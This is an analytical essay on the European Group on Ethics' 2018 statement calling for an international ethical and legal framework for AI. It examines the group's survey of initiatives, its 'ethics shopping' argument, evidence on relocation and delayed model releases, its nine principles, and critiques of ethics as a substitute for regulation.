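# The European Group on Ethics' 2018 call for an international ethical and legal framework for AI

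## The ethics group and the AI initiatives it surveyed

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* calls for an internationally recognised ethical and legal framework for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a panel of independent advisers to the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, published the 20-page text in Brussels on 9 March 2018. By then, companies, engineering associations, universities, governments and the United Nations had all begun work on the ethics of AI. The EGE surveyed this work, called it "a patchwork of disparate initiatives", and urged the Commission to start a process to bring the initiatives together.

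### The group and its standing

In November 1991 the European Commission set up a group of advisers on the ethics of biotechnology. In December 1997 it replaced them with the EGE, whose remit covers all of science and technology. *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021) gives this history and renews the group for an indefinite period. In March 2018 the EGE was still working under a five-year mandate from 2016.

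The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2016/827* (2016), a version of that mandate which the Commission replaced within days, sets out how the group works. The President of the Commission appoints up to 15 members, who serve in a personal capacity and get their travel costs but no pay. They are free to reach their own conclusions but have rather less freedom to choose what they work on. They can take up a subject on their own initiative only if the Commission agrees, and the Commission also approves the work programme and runs the secretariat.

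The group's main product is the Opinion, which must review the state of the science, analyse the ethical issues thoroughly and make recommendations. When an Opinion would take too long, the group can issue a Statement instead and follow it with a full Opinion if necessary. The text on AI is a Statement, which probably partly explains why it is thin. Its survey of existing initiatives runs to about a page and a half, and the members did not explain how they picked the entries.

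All 15 members of the group adopted the statement. They had been in office for about a year. The European Commission's *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017) announced their appointment on 30 March 2017 and listed their fields as the natural and social sciences, the humanities, philosophy, ethics and law. Christiane Woopen chaired the group. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he was the only rapporteur and also directed the university's institute for "design for values", the study of how engineers build moral choices into what they make. That interest shows in the statement, which mentions the values behind a design several times.

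The EGE's role is advisory, so its statement is not binding and the Commission was free to ignore it. On the second page, the members took sole responsibility for the contents and warned readers not to treat them as an official position of the Commission, although Commission staff had helped prepare the text. Any influence it had would have to come from its arguments and timing. It had little competition at the time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes it as "a promising outline" in a young field with "no authoritative overviews".

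### What the statement covers, and the quotation marks around "autonomous"

The EGE defined its subject broadly. A footnote to the summary lists classical AI, machine learning (in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer), deep learning, robotics, and mechatronics, which combines AI with sensors and mechanical and electrical engineering. The members treated these as one subject because the technologies were converging in the same products, such as self-driving cars, which need image recognition as well as motors and brakes. Their examples range from deep-sea robots to programs that trade shares in milliseconds. They included military uses on the grounds that the software in weapons differs little from the software in civilian systems.

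The group worried most about the opacity and ownership of these systems. There may be no intelligible explanation for a strategy that a system has taught itself, and the data it learned from may no longer be available, so errors in the data stay in the system and nobody can trace them. The group was also concerned that the most advanced capabilities were accumulating largely in private hands and were mostly proprietary.

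The EGE also thought that public debate had settled on the wrong questions. Discussion of self-driving cars had narrowed to "trolley problems", thought experiments in which an accident is unavoidable and the car must "choose" whom to kill. The EGE objected that this encourages people to weigh lives lost against lives saved and overlook earlier questions about who designed the car so that it could end up in that position, which values guided them, and who gets to settle conflicts between those values. The group wanted the debate on weapons to shift to what human control over a weapon would consist of. It also asked whether people have a right to know they are dealing with a machine when they use software agents such as Siri and Alexa, and whether there should be limits on what a system may suggest to someone based on a profile of them.

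The group's members put "autonomous" in quotation marks because they held that only human beings are autonomous in the ethical sense. In their account, autonomy is a term from philosophy for the capacity of persons to legislate for themselves by choosing the norms they will live by and the goals they will pursue. It typically involves self-awareness and the ability to act on reasons and values. The members called applying the word to a machine "somewhat of a misnomer", but kept it because scientists and the public already used it for the highest degree of automation, which was all they meant by it.

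If no artefact is autonomous in the ethical sense, none can have the moral standing of a person or share in human dignity. Dignity is the foundation of human rights, and the members took it to require that people can intervene in matters that concern them. It would therefore be wrong to let machines manage people the way they manage warehouse stock, even where that is technically possible. It also follows that moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", cannot pass to a machine. The members' list of senses includes accountability, praise and blame, and liability, the obligation to pay for damage.

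The first step is closer to a definition than a finding, because the members assumed without argument that no system could have self-awareness, "however advanced and sophisticated". A reader who thinks that question is open can still accept much of what follows, because the demand that people answer for the machines they build and use requires only that today's machines cannot answer for themselves. The EGE has since used the word "autonomous" without putting it in quotation marks. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the EGE and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, describes AI systems as increasingly "operationally autonomous", which keeps to the technical sense that the 2018 text had allowed.

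### The initiatives on the list

The table sets out what the EGE listed in 2018, apart from a resolution of the European Parliament, which needs more room.

| Issuer or host | Initiative | Kind | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) | *Ethically Aligned Design* | Policy paper | Nobody |
| ITU (International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency) | AI for Good Global Summit, summer 2017 | Conference | Nobody |
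| ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) | Work on AI ethics, including a joint conference with the AI society AAAI, February 2018 | Professional and academic work | Nobody |
| IBM, Microsoft, Google's DeepMind | Their own ethics codes | Company codes | At most the company, by its own choice |
| Companies with non-profit and academic partners | Partnership on AI | Membership body | Nobody in law |
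| OpenAI | OpenAI itself | Presented as a joint industry initiative | Nobody |
| Future of Life Institute | Asilomar AI Principles | 23 principles with hundreds of signatories | Nobody in law |
| Forum at the University of Montreal, November 2017 | Declaration for a responsible development of AI | Draft, open to public comment | Nobody |
| States party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons | Negotiation under a treaty | Nobody yet on this subject |
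| UN research institute UNICRI | Study of the governance of robotics and AI, in The Hague | Research | Nobody |
| Campaign groups such as the Foundation for Responsible Robotics | Work on AI "for good" or for a ban on autonomous weapons | Advocacy | Nobody |
| National governments | Rules for robots and AI, for instance on self-driving cars | Legislation in some countries, nothing in others | Those under each country's law |

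Only the item in the last row had legal force. The others varied widely in purpose and in who took part. An engineers' policy paper advises people who design systems, a summit is a meeting, and a company code is a promise that the company can rewrite. The EGE noted that the signatories of the Asilomar principles were mostly scientists, AI researchers and people from industry, whereas the organisers in Montreal had put their draft on an online platform and invited all sectors of society to comment.

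The members did not compare these documents, so a reader cannot learn from the statement whether, say, the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about anything. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020) later made this kind of comparison, checking the main frameworks against the main ethical issues and looking for gaps, such as how to share benefits fairly and how to assign responsibility.

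In its entry on weapons, the EGE wrote that a majority of the states in the Geneva talks had endorsed the principle of "meaningful human control", under which weapons that do not require such control should be prohibited. By that account, the states had endorsed a principle but had not yet agreed on a rule. Elsewhere in the same text, the EGE wrote that the meaning of "meaningful human control" still had to be worked out.

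The EGE wrongly gave OpenAI as an example of the broad initiatives that companies such as IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind had "joined forces" to create. Its other example was the Partnership on AI. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The announcement lists the donors, who had committed $1 billion between them, as Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. None of the three companies the EGE named is among them. Fortune (2015) also named Amazon's cloud business and Infosys as the corporate backers.

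Listing OpenAI among the ethics initiatives was an understandable mistake. Companies had put money into it, and it promised to publish its research, share any patents and collaborate freely with other institutions. But its founders had set it up as a laboratory to build advanced AI, with the stated aim of benefiting humanity, and an ethical framework would have to govern such laboratories. The mistake doesn't affect the EGE's argument about values, but it suggests that nobody checked the survey very closely, so the list can't be assumed to be complete or accurate.

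### What the European Parliament had already asked for

The European Parliament had addressed some of the same issues thirteen months earlier in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The EGE cited the committee report behind it, by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux. The Parliament cannot normally propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Here it requested a directive, a type of EU law that member states then write into their national law. Because the resolution was only a formal request, it created no duties for anyone who built or used a robot.

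The Parliament started with liability. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a victim must prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. The Parliament thought this scheme would work poorly for robots able to learn, because such a robot might cause harm through something it learned after the sale, with no manufacturing defect and no identifiable person who could have foreseen the outcome. It asked the Commission to choose between strict liability, where the victim need only show damage and causation, and a "risk management" approach, which focuses on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. Under either approach, compulsory insurance would cover the damage, and a fund would cover uninsured cases.

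Many of the European Parliament's other proposals anticipate the EGE's. It wanted common EU definitions, a register of advanced robots where necessary, and consideration of a European agency for robotics and AI. It argued that EU-level rules would avoid fragmentation of the internal market, and that without them Europe might have to follow standards set by other countries. It called for a "guiding ethical framework" for the design, production and use of robots, based partly on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. It also encouraged governments to set regulatory standards under the auspices of the United Nations.

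The Parliament also drafted the ethical part. Its annexed charter contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. Under the charter, for example, designers should fit obvious kill switches, make robots identifiable as robots when they deal with people, and get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

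The Parliament's text is mainly about robots. Its criteria for a "smart robot" include at least a minor physical support, so a chatbot would not qualify. Some passages apply beyond robots, such as the demand that people always be able to learn the rationale for an important decision taken with the help of AI. Its general principles concern civil use. A year later, the EGE's statement covered software of every kind, as well as weapons.

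The Parliament and the EGE held nearly the same view of autonomy but drew different conclusions from it. The Parliament also described a robot's autonomy as "purely technological", and held that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human. Yet it asked the Commission to explore, among other long-term options, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. The EGE did not mention this proposal by name, but its position ruled the proposal out, because it had counted the duty to compensate among the forms of responsibility that can never pass to a machine.

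## Whether fragmentation was real and harmful

The EGE argued for a common framework in a few paragraphs near the middle of its statement. It began by saying that AI and robotics were advancing faster than people were answering the questions they raised, and that those working on answers were doing so separately.

The members saw three dangers in this. If rules differ between regions, AI development and use may move to those with lower ethical standards, which they called "ethics shopping". If certain regions, disciplines, demographic groups or companies dominate the debate, other people's interests may be left out. Discussions at the time also sometimes lacked an overview of the systems that engineers were likely to develop in the next decade, which left regulators with a blind spot.

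Of the risks the EGE named, only ethics shopping, the relocation of AI work to places with lower ethical standards, depends on fragmentation. The same companies could dominate a single global forum, and a single regulator could fail to look ahead. So the case for a common framework depends heavily on relocation, which the EGE covered in one sentence, without figures or an example of a company that had moved.

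It was also early to worry about companies moving to escape ethical rules. A company will leave for that reason only if the rules bind it, complying costs more than moving, and it can keep its customers after the move. In March 2018 hardly anything on the EGE's list was binding, so companies had little reason to leave, and the claim is best read as a forecast about laws that mostly did not exist yet.

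### How far the guidelines agreed

A year after the statement, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich published in *Artificial Intelligence* the comparison that the EGE had left out. They searched four web pages that collect AI guidelines, searched Google for phrases such as "AI principles", and followed up the references in what they found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. They tagged the passages about ethical principles and sorted the tags into eleven groups.

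No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The EGE's statement is one of the 84, so it contributes to the counts. The table pairs each of the statement's nine headings with the nearest group, and some of the matches are loose.

| Heading in the statement | Nearest group in the review | Documents (of 84) |
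|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Dignity | 13 |
| Autonomy | Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Responsibility | Responsibility | 60 |
| Justice, equity, and solidarity | Justice and fairness; solidarity | 68; 6 |
| Democracy | None | – |
| Rule of law and accountability | Responsibility, which includes accountability | 60 |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Data protection and privacy | Privacy | 47 |
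| Sustainability | Sustainability | 14 |
| No heading | Transparency | 73 |
| No heading | Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| No heading | Trust | 28 |

The EGE's choice of topics was fairly conventional, with some unusual additions. Its statement has headings for four of the five common principles. The exception is transparency, the most common, which the statement mentions under autonomy as something people need to intervene in a system or switch it off. The statement also has headings for dignity and sustainability, which fewer than one in five documents mention.

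These counts are weak evidence against the patchwork thesis because they measure vocabulary. A document counts as endorsing justice if it mentions bias, access or a right of appeal. Jobin and colleagues found less agreement when they compared what the documents meant. Some held developers responsible for what AI does, while others named designers, "institutions" or "industry". One accepted that AI might be held accountable much as a person would be, while several said that only humans can ever be responsible. The practical advice also conflicted. Collecting larger and more varied data sets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. The documents also left unclear which principle should take priority in a conflict and who should enforce any of them.

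By contrast, Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, put much of the variety down to wording in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), which drew on a comparison he had made with colleagues. If he is right, a common text should be easy to write, but if Jobin and colleagues are right, it might just hide the disagreements under shared words. Their examples are difficult to dismiss as differences in wording, because it matters a good deal to an injured person whether a developer or an institution has to answer for the injury.

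The review is also relevant to the EGE's worry about who dominates the debate. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the 84 documents, and EU institutions and member states produced another 19. No African or South American country had issued one. The method may explain part of that gap, since the review included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and so excluded any available only in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese. Industry was prominent but not dominant, with 19 documents from private companies and 18 from government agencies.

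The collection of documents has grown since then. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a review by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and nine co-authors that covers 200 guidelines, more than twice the earlier number.

### Two meanings of "ethics shopping"

Floridi used the EGE's phrase "ethics shopping" differently, to mean a company picking or adapting whichever principles justify what it already does, without having to relocate. He thought that with more than 70 sets of recommendations published in two years, a company could nearly always find one that suited it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether two companies were following the same standard.

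Floridi called relocation a "geographical variation" of this and discussed it mainly as "ethics dumping", in which an organisation carries out research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, then brings back the results. In his example, a company trains facial recognition on personal data in a country with weak privacy law and then sells the finished system in the EU.

The two problems need different remedies. For companies that pick convenient principles, Floridi wanted one clear, publicly accepted standard, and he thought the EU's Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 came close. A voluntary standard does very little about relocation, because it gives nobody a reason to leave and cannot stop anyone who does. To counter dumping, he proposed ethical conditions on public research money and certification that would show buyers where a product came from. He admitted that private research would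 be harder to influence. Europe could adopt both measures without waiting for global agreement, which weakens relocation as an argument for a global framework.

Floridi also gave an example, which the EGE had not, of rules apparently influencing where research takes place. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to be in control of a vehicle at all times. The United States is not a party to it, and he gave this as the reason most research on self-driving cars takes place there. The timing fits, but the United States also has many of the companies and much of the capital, and he did not try to separate these explanations.

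### Whether companies move, delay or withhold

The EGE used the relocation argument to support common standards. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules, OpenAI has since used the same argument to oppose even modest compliance requirements, warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight.

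For the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), researchers contacted 440 companies in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology, and analysed 71 interviews with founders and executives. Of the companies interviewed, 55 had moved to the United States and 13 to the United Kingdom. The main reasons were access to customers and funding, and in 11 cases investors had explicitly asked for the move. Regulation also came up often, and many founders thought that some EU rules, including the AI Act, slowed down experiments. Some saw the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as more flexible.

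Every company in the study had relocated only in part, usually by moving a holding company and a sales team, and all had kept technical and research staff in the EU. This is close to the opposite of what the EGE feared, since development of the technology stayed in the EU. The founders complained about fragmentation, but they meant the cost of dealing with different rules in each member state, and many left for a large market with fewer internal barriers. That does not look like a search for lower ethical standards. The European Investment Bank warned that the sample was not representative. The researchers had also sought out companies with headquarters outside the EU, so they could not show how many others had faced the same rules and stayed.

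Surveys of intentions give more alarming numbers. The Digital Poland Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem* (2022) reported that 16% of AI startups were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. Leaving would not have helped them much if they wanted European customers, because the Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act how will startups be impacted* pointed out. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* describes a more recent survey, in which 24% of founders had either moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. A technology trade association helped launch that survey.

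Measured rates are much lower. ITPro also cites an estimate by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that 3.3% to 4.3% of venture-backed startups move their headquarters, ten times the rate for comparable firms without venture capital. Both groups face broadly the same rules, so investors probably explain more of the difference than regulators do.

Large companies can also stay where they are and keep a product out of the stricter market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any,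 but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not enforceable until August 2026.

The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributed the gap between them to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. If so, much of the gap came from how regulators applied a shared standard, and a common text alone would not have prevented it. Delays have become less frequent, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market.

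Withholding a model from Europe shifts some use of AI, at least for a while, to places with looser rules. It doesn't move any development, and Europeans who lose the product also avoid whatever risk the rules address. Companies sometimes withhold products because of rules that aren't about ethics or privacy. DW reported that when Apple held back three AI features in 2024, it cited uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

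Many companies adapt to regulation. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey of European developers at small technology companies. A third had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. Regulation can also help employees who want higher standards. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, cites several studies in which staff used existing or expected laws to get funding for responsible AI work.

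On this evidence, ethics shopping in the EGE's sense looks like a minor part of how companies respond to regulation, so I would give it less weight than the EGE did.

However, none of these studies looked for the case the EGE had in mind, a company that takes a project abroad because it would be unacceptable at home.

### What common action might be worth

The European Parliament's research service tried to estimate the economic value of common EU action. Its study, *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), compared two kinds of action with a baseline in which the EU did nothing more. "Uniform" action meant highly harmonised EU legislation. "Coordinated" action meant that the EU and national governments would share responsibility, with governments keeping some freedom over policy.

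The estimate comes from a computable general equilibrium model, which treats the economy as linked sectors and calculates how a change in one affects the rest. The modellers entered changes in labour demand, labour supply, demand for products, investment and productivity. Hardly any data existed on how an ethical framework would affect these, so they based the size of the changes on a small survey of experts. The model projected that by 2030 coordinated action would add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs, while uniform action would add €221.8 billion and 3.3 million jobs.

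Evas acknowledged that there was no established method for this kind of estimate and no agreed definition of AI or of what EU action on ethics would cover. The survey was not strictly representative, and the results were "initial, indicative". A bigger problem is that the model assigns a value to ethical rules whose content the assessment left open. Some of the detailed results are also hard to believe as effects of an ethical framework for AI, such as employment in construction ending up 9.3% above the baseline under coordinated action.

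The comparison between the two options is more useful than the totals, though it mostly reflects the experts' preferences. They expected people to accept AI more readily if the rules took account of local beliefs. But uniform action scored higher on the other four qualitative criteria, which included legal certainty and the spread of European values abroad. Even taken at face value, the headline figure therefore supports a looser arrangement than a single set of rules.

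### The case against centralising

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade and environmental agreements to examine the separate question of whether one international body should govern AI. They found that a single body avoids duplicated work and makes it cheaper for poorer countries and civil society groups to take part, which would help with the EGE's concern about excluded voices. It can also stop institutions from working against each other, as happened when the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged for years the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

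However, central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Central institutions also face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, because powerful states tend to stay out of demanding agreements. Lobbyists may find one body easier to capture than many, although a company with enough staff can send someone to every meeting in a fragmented system. Cihon and colleagues see the greatest danger as "a fate worse than fragmentation", in which governments lock in a badly designed institution that then blocks better ones.

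They were also less hostile than the EGE to "forum shopping", in which states or campaigners choose the institution that suits them best. This can weaken rules, but it can also produce rules when one institution is stuck. Campaigners against landmines, for example, left a stalled UN forum and got a ban through a separate treaty. For AI, the three recommended watching whether existing bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps before anyone decided to centralise.

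Some of these objections don't apply to the EGE's proposal, because the common framework it asked for need not involve a new institution. But the danger of lock-in also applies to laws. University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* quotes Dr Trein, a researcher, describing the EU's system as "so heavy and politically costly" that adjusting it has already proved difficult. He sees more room for adaptation in the United States, where one state can try a rule and others can copy it if it works. The EU did amend the AI Act in 2026, so its rules can be changed.

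A common law does not stop companies from shopping for favourable regulators. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under the supervision of a national authority. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that authorities may interpret the Act differently and that companies will exploit the differences by choosing the sandbox within the EU that suits them.

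## What the group asked for and what it left out

The EGE made some of its requests in formal calls and others among its ethical principles. The list below separates the two and gives page numbers from the EGE's statement.

1. Hold a wide public debate on the ethics of AI and on the values that societies choose to build into it (p. 15).
2. Provide a platform that joins up the existing global initiatives (p. 15).
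3. Put the EU "at the vanguard" of this process, with the Commission launching and supporting it (p. 15).
4. Write ethical guidelines that could become a basis for global standards and legislation (p. 15).
5. Have the Commission investigate which existing legal instruments can deal with the problems, and whether it needs new ones (p. 20).
6. Clarify who is liable when an "autonomous" system causes damage, a task for governments and international organisations (p. 18).

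Some of these requests are much easier to check than others. Readers can check whether the Commission reviewed the law, but the EGE never described what a sufficiently wide debate would look like, so almost any large consultation could count as one. The group also called for more systematic research into the ethical, legal and governance aspects of these systems (p. 12), which is too general to test.

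The EGE did not write the guidelines in the fourth request itself. It offered nine principles as a "first step" towards them.

### The nine principles

The group said it based the principles on the EU's founding treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The table gives the most concrete demand under each heading.

| Principle | Most concrete demand | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Limits on leading people to believe that a machine is a human being | 16 |
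| Autonomy | Systems transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or switch them off | 16 |
| Responsibility | A precautionary approach, with no applications that pose unacceptable risks of harm | 16–17 |
| Justice, equity, and solidarity | Early action to find, report and neutralise discriminatory bias in data sets | 17 |
| Democracy | A right to education or information about new technologies and their ethical implications | 17–18 |
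| Rule of law and accountability | Clear liability for damage, and effective systems for mitigating harm | 18 |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Strict testing before release | 18–19 |
| Data protection and privacy | No use of data without informed consent | 19 |
| Sustainability | Policies that give priority to environmental protection | 19 |

One of the group's clearest demands, made under the principle of dignity, is that people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. The group argued that dignity depends partly on our relations with others, so we need to know whether we are dealing with a person. Earlier in the statement, it had only asked whether people have this right.

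Other entries are more ambitious and harder to apply. Under responsibility, the EGE wanted developers to build and use AI only in ways that serve the "global social and environmental good". It left democratic deliberation to define that good, but no such deliberation exists at a global level. Under justice, the group asked for new ways to share the gains from automation. It also worried that detailed data on individuals would put pressure on social insurance and healthcare, which rely on people sharing risks they can't fully predict. Safety covers protection from physical harm and hacking, as well as "emotional safety" in dealing with machines, a term the group did not define.

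Under privacy, the members suggested that "consideration may be given" to two new rights: a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". Taken literally, the second would rule out a fitness app that someone had chosen to install, unless they could waive the right.

The consent rule is stricter than the law the group said it was building on. Article 8 of the Charter, in the official text published by the European Union (2016), allows the processing of personal data with the person's consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law". A tax office that used statutory powers to process data without consent could therefore comply with the Charter and still break the EGE's principle. The members didn't mention the difference, so it is hard to tell whether they wanted to change the law or had summarised it carelessly.

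The EGE also left unclear who must carry out many of the duties it proposed. It assigned them to the technology itself, writing for instance that "softbots" must comply with data protection rules. But the group also insisted that no responsibility can pass to a machine, so someone else must carry these duties. On testing, however, it addressed AI developers directly.

### An ethical framework or a legal one

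On page 11 the EGE saw a clear need for a common, internationally recognised "ethical framework". In the summary on page 5 and the last sentence on page 20, it called for an "ethical and legal framework". The wording around these phrases is almost identical, and the text does not explain the difference. A voluntary code that enough countries endorsed would meet the call on page 11, but meeting the one on page 20 would also require law.

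The pages in between suggest that the members had in mind a sequence in which principles would lead to guidelines, and guidelines to standards and laws. They thought the principles could "guide reflection on binding law" (p. 12) and that guidelines might become a basis for legislation (p. 15). They also wanted investment in "efficient mechanisms of binding law" (p. 18). But the group hedged the step to law with "could" and "may" on pages 12 and 15, and it put the word "legal" in brackets in the passage on machines that pass for people.

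The longer phrase is the better guide to what the group asked for, since it appears in both the summary and the closing call. On that reading, ethical guidelines alone would not have met the request.

### The missing parts

The EGE did not say what legal form the framework should take. A treaty, a declaration or a set of similar national laws could each be "internationally recognised", but they differ greatly in how binding they are. The group asked the Commission to launch the process but did not say who should draft the framework, supervise it or hear complaints. It proposed no penalties and set no deadline, although it called the subject "a matter of great urgency".

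The group also gave no rule for conflicts between its principles. For example, when a car brakes by itself to prevent a collision, the autonomy principle supports letting the driver override the brakes, while the safety principle may support leaving the car in control. The group knew about this problem, since it had criticised the debate on self-driving cars for neglecting it (p. 11).

The draft of the EU's later Ethics Guidelines had the same gap. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reports that its drafters added a section on trade-offs after readers asked for help with conflicting principles. That section treats some rights, such as dignity, as absolute, and says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system should not go ahead in that form.

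Some of these omissions are defensible. The EGE was asking for an inclusive debate, and there would be little point in holding one if 15 advisers had already settled on a treaty and a regulator. But that doesn't excuse the EGE for omitting a timetable or for not indicating who would turn the results into a text.

Van den Hoven, who had drafted the statement, was more specific four months later, at a conference session the EGE organised in Toulouse in July 2018. According to Roberts (2018), in *Digital age 'desperately' needs ethical and legal guidelines*, he called for "an elaborate system of institutions" for AI like those that already exist for food, aviation and traffic. He listed inspection, monitoring, testing, certification and standardisation among the tasks and said they were "not there".

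These remarks were his own, not the group's position. The statement mentions inspection and certification only in a list of open questions (p. 8), and the group asked for strict testing before release without naming anyone to check the results. His comparison helps show that the text lacked a means of enforcement, such as an aviation authority's power to ground unsafe aircraft. But he was proposing a Europe-wide network with values based on the EU Charter, so even his proposal didn't settle who would do this work internationally.

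### Ethics in place of law

Some critics objected to the decision to talk about ethics at all. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, a practice known as ethics washing. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

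Within the EU, Wagner mainly criticised the Commission, which had announced that it would base ethics guidelines for AI on the Charter and build on the EGE's statement. He asked why it did not simply call for the implementation of fundamental rights in digital technologies. He argued that once a right becomes an ethical guideline, it is only a "potential" right. Nobody can go to court over it, and the Commission will probably turn it into law only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

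Wagner was right about the loss of legal force, but "simply" understates what enforcing the Charter would take. Article 51 applies the Charter to the EU's own institutions, and to member states only when they are implementing EU law. It does not mention companies, and the Charter does not bind governments outside the EU. To bind an AI developer, the EU generally needs legislation that turns a right into specific duties, as it did for privacy with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Wagner praised. Enforcing the Charter would therefore have required much of the legal work that the EGE asked for in its fifth and sixth requests.

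Those requests also make it hard to accuse the EGE of ethics washing, which Smuha defines as using ethical principles in place of regulation to avoid binding rules. A group trying to avoid such rules would be unlikely to ask for a review of the law. The charge better fits anyone who adopted the nine principles and ignored the rest of the statement.

Smuha coordinated the High-Level Expert Group that wrote the Ethics Guidelines, so she was partly defending her own work. She argued that ethics and law are both necessary and neither is sufficient, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. The EU's adoption of its binding AI Act in spring 2024, which Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, supports her last point.

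But that was six years after the statement, and ethics can also serve to delay regulation. Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020), in *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who complained in 2019 that industry was organising ethics debates for this purpose. He also objected that the High-Level Expert Group's chair had refused to include "red lines", or non-negotiable principles. The dates alone don't show whether the guidelines delayed the law or helped prepare for it.

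Wagner also criticised the EGE's list of principles, writing that it covered aspects of fundamental rights but added "completely unrelated" principles such as sustainability, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

Wagner was mostly wrong about sustainability. Article 37 of the Charter requires EU policies to include a high level of environmental protection, "in accordance with the principle of sustainable development". The preamble also mentions duties to future generations, as does the EGE's entry. In Wagner's favour, Article 37 is weaker than a right. Verfassungsblog describes it as a self-standing "principle", and under Article 52(5) courts can use the Charter's principles only to interpret the acts that implement them and to rule on their legality. A citizen could not rely on Article 37 alone to stop a data centre from being built.

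Wagner was right that the EGE never mentioned freedom of assembly, which Article 12 of the Charter protects. A right to be free from surveillance (p. 19) would, however, protect demonstrators to some extent. The group's reference to pluralism and diversity under democracy comes closest to covering culture, but it is less specific than the Charter's article on cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. Wagner could have added workers' rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining (Articles 27 and 28). The nine principles include none of these, even though the EGE had objected to machines managing people.

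Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, and the EGE's statement falls short on four. The EGE asked for outside participation (his first criterion) and did not offer ethics as a replacement for rights (his fifth). But it provided no independent oversight, did not explain how it had reached its decisions, did not justify including some rights and leaving out others, and did not say what should happen when an ethical commitment conflicts with existing law. Holding a call for a process to a standard meant for finished frameworks is a little unfair, but anyone who wanted to build on the text would have had to fill these four gaps.

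Van Dijk and Casiraghi argued that EU ethics bodies in general justify ethics as going beyond the law but then cite legal texts as its foundation, which makes it unclear what the ethics adds. The EGE's privacy entry is partly open to this criticism, since much of it is a requirement that systems comply with data protection law. Its two possible new rights go further, but they are the most tentative part of the entry.

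### Whether others would accept a European text

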